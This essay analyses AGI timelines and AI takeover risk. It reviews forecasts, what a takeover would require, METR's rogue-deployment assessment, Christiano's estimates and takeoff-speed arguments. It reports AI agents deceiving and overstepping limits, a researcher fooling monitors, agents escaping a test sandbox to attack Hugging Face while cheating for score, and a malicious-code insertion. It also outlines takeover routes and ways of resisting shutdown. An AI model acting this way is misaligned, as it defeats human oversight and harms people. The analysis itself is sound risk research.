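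Cotra moved the forecast from 2050 to 2040 in 2022 and now works at METR. Mother Jones reports that Cotra said in November 2026 that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. That is much earlier than 2050, though it isn't Cotra's median. The biological anchors report was useful because people could replace its inputs with better ones. Readers who planned around 2050 as if it were an empirical finding would have done badly.

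Baum and colleagues asked 21 experts at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on AGI, when AI would pass a Turing test by conversing like a human. The median answers were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. Chatbots can now pass for people in short typed conversations. If that counts as passing, it happened between the 10% and 50% dates, as should often be the case with a well-calibrated forecast. If passing requires a longer test with expert judges, it is too early to score the forecast.

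*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, a 2012 paper by Armstrong and Sotala, reviewed 95 dated predictions. Over a third of them put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, whenever that was. This range is convenient because it is close enough to interest people and far enough away that few will remember a wrong prediction. The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked the same as non-experts'. People still repeat this claim, but Katja Grace traced it to a data-handling mistake, which Sotala acknowledged.

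The newest forecasts differ from the earlier pattern because their dates are so near that people will still remember the forecasts when those dates pass, as with a forecast made in November 2026 that AGI will arrive in 2027.

The most thorough recent scoring is by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with about 18 months of results and includes his own forecasts for the LEAP panel:

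| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion a year (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
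| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on both benchmarks, but he still predicted much slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, assuming six to eighteen months would have worked well.

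The largest error was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd judges that AI solved one in September 2026, when OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes result. He had given AI only a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027.

*AI 2027* also did well by this measure, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, but the score depends on what one counts. An earlier grading gave 65%, and a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that this mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. AI's speedup of AI research, which drives the whole scenario, had reached only 17% of the predicted level. METR's report then changed this picture, and Lifland and colleagues now put AI's effect on the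 pace of progress five months ahead of the scenario. Because the result for this central quantity went from far behind to ahead within a year, and so much depends on one company's data, it is hard to call the forecast either a success or a failure.

### What a record is worth

Forecasters have erred in both directions. A major mathematical proof, for example, came decades earlier than researchers surveyed in 2024 expected. This record is a reason to distrust confident forecasts, including any that name a single year, and to spread one's probabilities over more years, including the next few. Past failures are often used to dismiss any forecast of AGI, but they don't support the view that AGI must be far away.

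Todd's results are better evidence of a bias, since most of the errors were in the same direction, but the questions were closely related. If AI progress is faster than expected, a forecaster will be wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue together, so five misses may be little more evidence than one. Todd partly explains his own errors this way. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. A forecaster who now corrects for past pessimism assumes that the next surprise will also be faster progress than expected. The AI Futures Project corrected its model in December 2025, moved its dates back by years, and had to reverse most of the change within eleven months.

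A good record on benchmarks is also weak evidence about the date of AGI, because no forecaster has yet had to infer AGI from a benchmark score and seen whether the inference was right. The closest available check is the economy. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, counts this as correct. So the people who underestimated what AI would be able to do were roughly right about how little it would change the economy as a whole. This record supports earlier dates for what AI can do inside a company, but gives much less support for moving up dates that depend on the rest of the world adopting it.

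## What a takeover would require, and whether that comes before or after AGI

The date that matters for takeover is when AI systems could win a struggle with humans for control and then keep it. This could come before AGI, at about the same time, or much later, so we can't tell when AI could take over from a forecast of what it will be able to do at work.

AI capable of a takeover could come before or after AGI. Suppose the first AGI costs as much to run as a skilled employee, and its developer has enough chips for 10,000 copies. The copies could do any office job, but 10,000 office workers can't conquer a country. Another AI system might fail any test of AGI because it is very bad at architecture and tax law, yet be so good at breaking into computers and manipulating people that nobody could stop it.

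Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) reproduces three lectures that Paul Christiano gave in Toronto in November. Christiano helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human ratings and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals of their own and deciding what happens on Earth, as humans do now. He says anyone who wanted to stop them, even Donald Trump, would have as little chance as one person trying to stop the American military.

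How capable AI must be to reach that position depends on its opponents. The same system would have a better chance if armies, banks and factories already ran on AI, and a worse one if the defenders had equally capable AI that reliably worked for them.

### What AI would need

Most accounts of how a takeover might happen involve some of the following:

- skill at hacking, persuasion, weapons design or scientific research
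- many copies working together
- access to money, computers and physical infrastructure
- a way to keep the electricity on and replace worn-out chips without human help

An AI wouldn't necessarily need all of these. If it could seize existing weapons, for instance, it wouldn't have to design new ones.

Hacking is the least disputed requirement. Christiano said in his second lecture that current systems are already adept at complex cyberattacks on businesses and governments, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Few people doubt that many copies of an AI could run at once, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Christiano thinks that if progress continues as it has since 2018, in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything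 and think much faster.

People disagree more about what that many AI scientists would achieve. Over roughly the past seventy years, the number of academic papers published annually has grown more than a hundredfold, with no obvious matching acceleration in science or the economy. Sceptics infer that a huge population of AI scientists would soon be waiting for experiments, equipment and data. One reply is that they would also share ideas and build on them much faster than people do. That would help with theory, but much less with an experiment that takes six months no matter who runs it.

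New weapons would also take time to develop. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from its first design to large-scale production. Developing a weapon requires specialised factories, particular materials and repeated tests, and would be even harder in secret. The scenarios in Christiano's lecture include new weapons, but also AI taking control of robots and infrastructure that people have already built, which would avoid much of the delay.

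Whether an AI could persuade enough people to follow it is also disputed. Leaders who won the loyalty of millions relied on personal presence and a record people knew, and an AI that communicates by text or video may have neither. If it used a human figurehead, it would depend on that person. But it might not need loyalty, since plenty of people will work for a stranger online if they are paid. Governments can freeze the bank accounts used to pay them, but must identify those accounts first.

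The most important disagreement is about the last item on the list. An attack severe enough to disable human society would probably, within days or weeks, stop the electricity grid that powers the AI and the trade that supplies its chips and spare parts. People who think the AI could overcome this obstacle answer with a thought experiment in which every human has died and one brilliant AI remains, running on a chip attached to a solar panel, with two remote-controlled robots. Solar panels can work for thirty years and chips can last for decades. The robots could collect more of both from abandoned buildings, repair each other and slowly rebuild industry.

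The thought experiment shows that an AI could in principle survive without the grid. But the AI would need robots that can do skilled repairs in places they have never seen, and robots have improved much less than AI mathematicians. If a takeover required such robots, it could come years after AI had surpassed humans at all intellectual work.

A patient AI could avoid the problem by keeping humans alive and at work. Stalin rose to power over several years through alliances inside a party that already ruled the country, and other people handled the logistics. An AI that similarly gained control of existing institutions could leave people running the power stations until machines could replace them. The AI would need less technology than it would for a war, but it would need more cunning and would have to avoid discovery for longer. So a takeover requires a self-sufficient machine economy only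 if the AI intends to do without people from the start.

To keep control, AI would also have to survive attempts to shut it down. Christiano thinks it could be hard to get enough people to agree to a shutdown, particularly if AI was disrupting their efforts to organise. Companies and countries that stopped using AI would also be at a disadvantage against those that carried on.

### Agents that act without permission

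Some evidence suggests that danger could come before AGI. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 and summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR mainly assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR studied the companies' most capable internal models and non-public information about how the companies used them.

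METR found that when progress was easy to check, the agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do, all of which a takeover would probably need.

METR then considered whether the agents would attempt anything harmful. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

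Finally, METR examined the safeguards. The companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The leading models do their hardest reasoning in writing, where a monitor can read it, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did.

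METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had prioritized shutting it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

METR was cautious, describing only what agents could "plausibly" have done. Its findings cover the models of early 2026, which are now well behind the best. METR expected the reassuring part of its conclusion, that a determined company could shut the agents down, to weaken.

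Two months later, OpenAI lost control of some of its agents during an internal test of their hacking skills. It had designed the test environment to keep them off the internet, but they got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 took part in the attack. They divided up and coordinated the work themselves. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that, according to Christiano, they were cheating to get a good score.

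There are many smaller cases. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* mentions one in which a Claude agent tried to insert malicious code into open-source software during a British government evaluation. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) scores such cases for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions. Twenty-five of the incidents involve both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident if the companies had applied it, though it may be less reliable with later agents.

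These incidents support one premise of the takeover argument, that training can produce systems that pursue a goal by means their developers never wanted. They also show skill at hacking and teamwork, but this falls far short of the ability to take over. OpenAI was still in charge after the Hugging Face attack and changed how it tests and protects its agents. It had also started those agents itself, so they only partly fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment.

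Christiano thinks the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences, in his view, were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. He worries about the same thing happening with a much more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, suspects that many people will not believe such an incident could grow into a takeover. He finds it plausible, but lists several ways it could end better. The AI might get its reward and lose interest in controlling anything else, it might judge the risk too great, or people might notice while they could still reverse the damage.

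### Christiano's forecast

Christiano said in a podcast interview, which Dwarkesh Patel published a week after the first lecture, that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

He reasons roughly as follows:

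1. AI is taking over the work of AI research, which could make progress much faster.
2. Within a year this could produce systems much better than humans at almost everything.
3. Training rewards high scores. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.
4. Companies' methods of assessing risk would probably not reveal the danger in time.
5. Slowing down at that point would be hard, because the companies' security is weak and somebody could steal the models or methods and carry on.

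His view changed in the autumn for two main reasons. The first was AI's run of mathematical results, which he thinks brought more progress in October than the previous decade had. He asks what would happen if AI research went the same way. AI research is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power for experiments, but AI companies are putting far more money and effort into automating it. The second reason was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

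| Date | What Christiano was estimating | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Takeover in which many or most humans die | 10–20% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | 4% |
| September 2026 | The same within three years | 15% |
| November 2026 | Takeover within one year | About 10% |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence within one year if companies don't slow down | About 1 in 3 |
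| November 2026 | Takeover if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can | About 1 in 2 |

Christiano's 2023 figure, from Fortune's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, had no deadline. He also said that year that the chance of doom might rise to 50% shortly after human-level AI arrived, so he already thought the later steps of the argument were likely. The main change has been in the dates. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel described Christiano's 2023 timelines as "relatively modest", at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, but did not name the milestone.

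The November figures fit together fairly well. Multiplying a one-in-three chance of superintelligence by an even chance of takeover gives

1/3 × 1/2 ≈ 17%.

Christiano puts the risk over the next year at "significantly more than" 10% if companies race ahead without precautions, and at about 10% allowing for the possibility that they won't. The match is only approximate, because the even chance has no one-year limit and AI might take longer than a year to seize power.

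The rise from 4% to 10% in two months is harder to explain. Infobae reports that Christiano put the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress at about 50% in September and about two-thirds in November, without much confidence in the data. If the risk were proportional to that probability and nothing else had changed, it would have risen from 4% to about 5%. He must also have come to expect the acceleration sooner, or to think it more dangerous. Some of the difference may come from the wording, since "catastrophic loss of control" and "takeover" may not cover the same events.

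Christiano doesn't claim to have a model that produces these figures. He calls any number for this risk somebody's subjective opinion, and gives even the three-year forecast only as "high risk". His estimates are worth taking seriously because he has worked on the problem for a decade and once expected it to be less urgent. But other worried experts don't fully corroborate them. Most still think a takeover is more likely to be a few years away than a few months, and Mother Jones points out that the people who fear one are a small circle. Ajeya Cotra, for example, who expects AI systems that emerge from a feedback loop of self-improvement to overpower human civilisation very easily, is married to Christiano and works at METR, whose findings changed his mind. In his survey of forecasts, published the same month, Mowshowitz considers it unlikely but realistically possible that humanity will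 pass the point of no return in 2027.

In Christiano's scenario, AI first becomes excellent at AI research, then passes the human level at everything else on its way to superintelligence, perhaps within months. If this is right, it doesn't matter much whether the danger begins before or after AGI, because people who waited for AGI to act would have very little time left.

### Years of progress per year

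The other side accepts that AI may match humans at intellectual work quite soon but expects the world to change slowly afterwards. The two sides disagree about takeoff speed, which people usually measure as the time from AGI to superintelligence, though definitions of both vary widely.

Cotra thinks this disagreement is now the most important one. A decade ago people argued about whether AGI was more than a century away or might come within twenty years. Today many people who aren't especially worried about extinction also expect AGI within ten years, or say it is already here. Cotra thinks they expect AI to take a very long time after that to transform the real world, so the dispute is still mostly about timelines. The people who give the earliest dates often mean a weaker kind of AGI, which makes the gap look longer.

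Cotra therefore proposes measuring takeoff by its effects on physical technology. She defines one year of progress as the average annual improvement that scientists and engineers have made over the past twenty years in things like batteries, materials, chemicals, robots and spacecraft. She then supposes that AI becomes able to do all of these scientists' and engineers' intellectual work in mid-2028, and asks how many years of progress their fields will make in each calendar year after that.

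In a fast takeoff, AI first improves itself through software, and for some months progress in batteries and robots barely speeds up. The resulting superintelligence then takes months, weeks or even days to develop technology that would have taken humans centuries. In a slow takeoff, AI still speeds up its own development, but it also has to automate physical work, including making chips and building the factories and power plants that supply them. People would see the physical signs earlier, and the world would become unrecognisable over several years. With no takeoff, AI speeds up research modestly, or only keeps it from slowing down as discoveries get harder.

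The figures in this table are invented, but they show how different these outcomes are:

| Years of progress per calendar year | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | No takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six months after automation | 2 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Next six months | 200 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Second year | 500 | 20 | 1.2 |
| **Total progress after two years** | **601 years** | **24.5 years** | **2.4 years** |

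The slow takeoff is ahead for the first six months. Ordinary technology could therefore look less affected just before a fast takeoff than early in a slow one, so a lack of visible change would be poor evidence that nothing dramatic was about to happen.

Takeoff speed also determines how much a head start matters. Suppose one side gets this AI six months before its rival, which progresses at the ordinary pace until it gets the same AI. A year after the first side started, its lead is about 100 years of technology in the fast case, two and a half years in the slow case and five weeks with no takeoff. A 100-year lead could decide a war, but a five-week lead almost certainly wouldn't. The same arithmetic applies if the side with the head start is a group of AI systems that keep their discoveries secret.

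Cotra's argument explains much of the disagreement. It fits the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, who expected powerful AI this century but thought humans would stay in charge for centuries afterwards. Timelines don't explain all of the disagreement, though, because those sceptics also thought AI was less likely to have dangerous goals, and someone could expect an extremely fast takeoff and still think the AI would do exactly what its developers intended.

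The measure also leaves out takeovers that use existing technology. If an AI gained power by breaking into computers and bribing officials, or if people gradually let it make their decisions, progress in batteries and materials might never look unusual. Slow technological progress makes a sudden military victory less likely, but it is weaker evidence against these other routes.

### Institutions as a brake

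*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) offers the most developed case for slow change. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast society changes will depend more on how quickly people and organisations adapt than on AI's abilities. This view grew out of an earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet, which were also transformative, and objected to treating it like a separate species.

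Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still needs clinical trials, which take years because of safety risks and regulation. The researchers think such bottlenecks could change. They want to know whether testing could be faster without being less safe, and they criticise people who protect existing practices for their own sake.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that progress on checkable tasks will carry over to open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research and write it up as papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. That is evidence against an imminent takeoff, because a company can't hand its research over to agents that can't recognize good research. Models are improving so fast that the result may soon be out of date, so they plan to repeat the test regularly.

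If they are right, takeover could be far off even if AGI is near. An AI system would have few means of taking over if few organisations trusted it with money, weapons or machinery, and people would have years to notice failures and build defences as it spread. Passive loss of control would also be slow, since people can hand decisions to AI only as fast as they adopt it.

One reply is that AI could speed up its own adoption. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* points out that a company adopting computers had to find IT staff, security experts and specialist software, whereas AGI could do all of that itself. The company could sign a contract today, and tomorrow the AI could start connecting itself to the company's systems and planning how to train the human staff. But the essay also calls regulation a very strong reason to expect a longer delay. A hospital that wants an AI doctor may have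 to wait for permission even if the system is easy to install.

The more serious reply is that an AI trying to seize power wouldn't have to wait for anyone to adopt it. Hugging Face had not adopted the agents that attacked it. Laws, professional standards and cautious managers slow people who ask permission, but do much less to stop an intruder. So the slow adoption of computers and electricity is a poor guide to what a hostile AI could do, even if it helps predict AI's effect on employment.

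This doesn't remove every bottleneck. Breaking into a chip factory's computers doesn't make the machines run faster, and an intruder still has to get past defenders, who will have AI too. Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and think people most neglect resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Better computer security and backup systems would help against both criminals and unauthorised AI agents. Such defences could postpone the date when AI could take over, but only if people built them in time.

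Some people doubt that this date is near. Antena 3 reports that Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and prominent critic of the industry, accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation but sees no credible near-term scenario in which humanity dies out. His remark is about extinction, though, and a takeover could leave most people alive. Takeover would remain impossible only if human defences kept ahead of AI indefinitely or AI always lacked something essential, such as strategic judgement. AI's present weaknesses are evidence about what it will be able to do in the next few years, but they provide little evidence about the next century.

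The constraints that Kapoor and colleagues describe are also weakest inside the AI companies, which adopt each new model as soon as they can and increasingly use it to build the next one. An AI could become far more capable inside such a company while hospitals and factories were still deciding whether to buy an older model. The constraints would slow it only when it tried to use its capabilities outside the company, and by then its developers might already have lost control of it.

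## Whether takeover is more likely if AGI comes sooner

If AGI comes early, any takeover that depends on it could come early too. Whether takeover also becomes more likely depends on whether an early AGI is more likely to lead to it than a late one.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the conditional risk is 30% if AGI comes before 2030 and 10% if it comes later. Someone who gives even odds on the date should put the overall risk at

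(0.5 × 0.30) + (0.5 × 0.10) = 0.20, or 20%.

Someone who gives early arrival only a one-in-five chance should put it at

(0.2 × 0.30) + (0.8 × 0.10) = 0.14, or 14%.

These two people agree about how dangerous AGI would be at either date, and their totals differ only because their timelines do. If the conditional risk were 10% at both dates, their timelines wouldn't affect the total.

Postponing AGI until after 2030 would cut the risk from 30% to 10% only if the date itself causes the difference. Patients who leave hospital after two days are usually healthier than those who stay for two weeks, but sending the second group home early wouldn't cure them. Similarly, AGI might come early because AI turns out to be easy to improve, which would also make takeoff fast. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives this as a reason to expect slower takeoffs on longer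 timelines. A ban on large training runs until 2035 would delay AGI without making AI any harder to improve, so the risk might stay higher than if AGI were naturally ten years away.

### Why an early AGI might be worse

Forethought, a research organisation, compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It thinks the risk of takeover is quite likely lower in the later scenarios, though it describes the analysis as a rough research note.

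Takeover could be less likely if AGI comes later, partly because alignment researchers would have longer to work. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which has produced much of the field, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If that continued, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027, and six to 55 times as large in 2045. Growth over such a long period is far from certain, since a movement can run out of money or its members can lose interest. And if spending on more capable AI grows faster than spending on alignment, an extra decade could leave alignment researchers further behind.

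Governments would also have longer to prepare. In the 2027 scenario, Forethought expects them to have adopted little AI and signed no binding international agreements about it. By 2035 they would have had a decade of experience with systems at least as capable as those of early 2026. Those systems could have helped improve computer security, but the systems might also have spread propaganda or helped people make biological weapons. Forethought only weakly expects the benefits to outweigh the harm.

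The pressure to rush is a weaker reason to fear early AGI in particular. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. That pressure depends on how close the rivals are. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Dario Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Waiting wouldn't necessarily widen those gaps. Forethought thinks that by 2045 China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead. The race could then be just as close, and the companies now talking about safety might no longer be in it.

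The speed of takeoff may matter most. Many plans for preventing a takeover rely on weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones, find security flaws and help with alignment research. These plans work less well if the next system is far more capable than the last trusted one. Takeoff could be fast even if AGI comes late, particularly if a lot of unused computing power has accumulated by then.

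### Altman's safest quadrant

Sam Altman made the best-known argument that an early AGI could be safer. In his 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he considered short and long timelines, each with a slow or fast takeoff, and wrote that many people at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination. A slow takeoff would give people time to solve safety problems by experiment. He argued that short timelines would make a slow takeoff more likely because there would be less of a "compute overhang", and that they also seemed to make coordination easier.

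A compute overhang is computing power that already exists, or that companies could quickly buy, and that they could use immediately after a new discovery. As an invented example, suppose one copy of the first AGI needs 1,000 chips. If a company discovers how to build it while it owns 100,000 chips, it can run 100 copies immediately. If it makes the discovery eight years later, when it owns 10 million chips, it can run 10,000 copies, so it could put a hundred times as many artificial researchers to work on the next model.

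The overhang argument is strongest if AGI requires a new idea. If AGI instead requires more chips, it will arrive when there are just enough of them, whether in 2028 or 2048. There could still be many copies, because the chips used to train a model can run a large number of them. In either case, the size of the overhang depends on how many chips are available at the time of the discovery, so a later date makes it larger only if people keep building chips in the meantime.

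Critics attacked Sam Altman when the *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2024 that he was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to make more chips. Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* pointed out that many people in AI safety expect a larger supply of chips to make AGI come sooner and takeoff go faster. An accelerationist could reply that progress stays gradual if companies use chips as soon as they get them. A comment on the article says this kind of reply tacitly assumes that the arrival date of superintelligence is fixed. If superintelligence were certain to arrive on 29 August 2047, starting takeoff earlier would make it slower, but more chips could bring that date forward too.

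The claim that the overhang was small in 2023 is also doubtful. AI companies could still afford far more computing power than they used, and they have multiplied the amount they use every year since. Anyone who had discovered how to build AGI that year could have expanded it very quickly.

Rose Hadshar and Alex Lintz developed the case further in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. They think the overhang is plausibly smaller now than it will be later, since new computing technology or a rush of investment could suddenly increase the supply of chips. A moratorium on large training runs would enlarge it directly, because companies could keep buying chips that they weren't allowed to use for training. Hadshar and Lintz also argue that time is more valuable during takeoff than before it, so it makes sense to trade one for the other. Researchers can certainly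 learn more from a nearly superhuman system than from a theory about one. But a company that reaches AGI two years early gives up two years of preparation and may find that takeoff is no slower.

Events since 2023 have supported part of Altman's argument. Companies have released a series of gradually improving models, and people have learned a good deal from the models' failures. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* describes how OpenAI came to rely on such experience instead of planning for theoretical scenarios. Coordination has gone less well. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the world still lacks the technical and political tools to slow progress deliberately. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI responded that AI might one day accelerate its own development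 so much that the world would need to pace it. Altman's case for short timelines also depended on a slow takeoff, which looks less likely than it did in 2023, given the evidence that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed.

### If AGI is a different kind of machine

The researcher Steven Byrnes gives another reason to fear a late AGI in his 2025 essay *Foom and Doom*. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden rise in an AI's abilities.) Byrnes doesn't expect language models to become superintelligent. He thinks somebody will eventually find a more brain-like algorithm that keeps learning from its own experience, and that a human-level mind of this kind might need only about one chip. The world already has millions of suitable chips. An obscure research project could therefore turn into superintelligence with little warning, in a world not very different from today's.

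Byrnes also expects such a system to be harder to align. Language models are first trained to imitate human writing, which may account for much of their acceptable behaviour. Forethought considers this difference between the two kinds of system the most convincing reason to think early AGI could be safer. It seems much harder to teach human goals to a machine that learned from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft than to one that has read most of what people have written about right and wrong.

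If Byrnes is right, the danger depends on the kind of AI rather than the date. Brain-like AI would be as unfamiliar if it were discovered in 2028 as in 2048, though it would have fewer chips to run on in 2028. An early AGI based on language models would be safer only if it didn't quickly lead to brain-like AI, and companies would probably use it to look for better learning algorithms straight away. If the early AGI were trustworthy, it could help people prepare for what it found.

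Nobody has built the AI that Byrnes describes, and his low estimate of the computing power it needs comes largely from reasoning about the brain. Language models have progressed so much since he wrote that they now seem more likely to reach AGI first. But companies increasingly train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards results instead of imitation. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a good score on a test. So the advantage of a familiar kind of AI may already be shrinking, even without a new algorithm.

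A simpler reason to prefer AGI arriving early is that there would be fewer robots, automated factories and autonomous weapons for a hostile AI to seize. But the danger would remain if the AI could behave well for ten years while people built more of them, perhaps to its designs.

On balance, an early AGI still looks more dangerous. If AGI arrived in the next year or two, alignment researchers would have to rely on roughly what they know now, which is not enough to be confident that it would be safe. The arguments for preferring an early date hold only if something else also goes right, such as a slow takeoff or a safe successor.

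### The estimates people have given

Few people have published estimates of how the risk from AGI depends on when it arrives. In September 2022 Eli Lifland asked for such estimates in a *Forecasting thread* on two forums whose readers include many people worried about AI. He gave his own answers, and the thread led to a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend* (2022). Both the thread and the question concern existential catastrophe from AI, which overlaps with takeover but isn't the same thing.

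| AGI arrives | Lifland's chance of this date | Lifland's risk if it does | Metaculus risk if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 50% |
| 2025–2029 | 8% | 60% | 50% |
| 2030–2039 | 28% | 55% | 28% |
| 2040–2059 | 25% | 50% | 16% |
| 2060 or later (Metaculus: to 2099) | 38% | 45% | 15% |

It is unclear how many people the Metaculus figures represent, so they are weak evidence about what forecasters in general think. They also aren't independent of the thread.

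The figures in both columns fall as AGI gets later, but Metaculus' fall much more steeply. Lifland thought timelines mattered "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount". He gave a 10% chance that alignment would turn out to be fairly easy, in which case the date would hardly matter. He gave another 20% to success mainly through hard technical work, which extra years would help. He gave a further 20% to success that also required governments and companies to slow down together. He wasn't sure that a later date would help with this, because the companies leading by then might not care about alignment at all.

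The more steeply risk falls as AGI arrives later, the more news about timelines should change one's estimate of the overall risk. Lifland's timing forecast gives an overall risk of about 50% when combined with his own risk figures and about 22% when combined with those from Metaculus. If a forecaster moved to a 50% chance of AGI in 2025–2029, 30% in the 2030s and 20% in the two decades after that, the overall risk would rise from about 50% to about 57% using Lifland's risk figures, and from about 22% to about 37% using those from Metaculus.

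These estimates are also four years old. In 2022, forecasters had to imagine very fast progress, perhaps from a sudden breakthrough, to get AGI by 2029. Many people now expect AGI by about that date from systems they have been able to study for years. A forecaster could therefore lower the 60% without changing their mind about anything else, or raise it after seeing how those systems behave.

Forecasters' risk estimates differ from one another much more than any one forecaster's estimate changes with the date AGI arrives. In the same thread, the AI researcher Quintin Pope gave a 5% risk for AGI arriving between 2025 and 2030, and Katja Grace gave 11%. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the worried and sceptical participants' final estimates for 2100 differed by a factor of more than 150. The highest and lowest Metaculus figures for different dates differ by a factor of just over three.

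### How long it would be worth waiting

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long a delay would be best for people alive today if waiting makes AGI safer. He compares developing superintelligence to having a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he supposes that an aligned superintelligence could cure ageing and most illness.

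People in his model have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, but with it they die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds today and live about 1,400 more years on average. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would give people more expected years of life as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%, because (1 − 0.97) × 1,400 is about 40. That threshold depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised the average only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%.

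In the more realistic version, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best waiting time in years is

***t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]**

where:

- *p*₀ is the risk of launching now.
- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40 or 0.025.
- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007.
- *r* measures the speed of safety progress. If research removes a fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*).

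If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

If the initial risk is 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the quantity in brackets is 0.20 × 0.130 / 0.0243, or about 1.07. Its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing by 0.105 gives 0.67 years, or about eight months.

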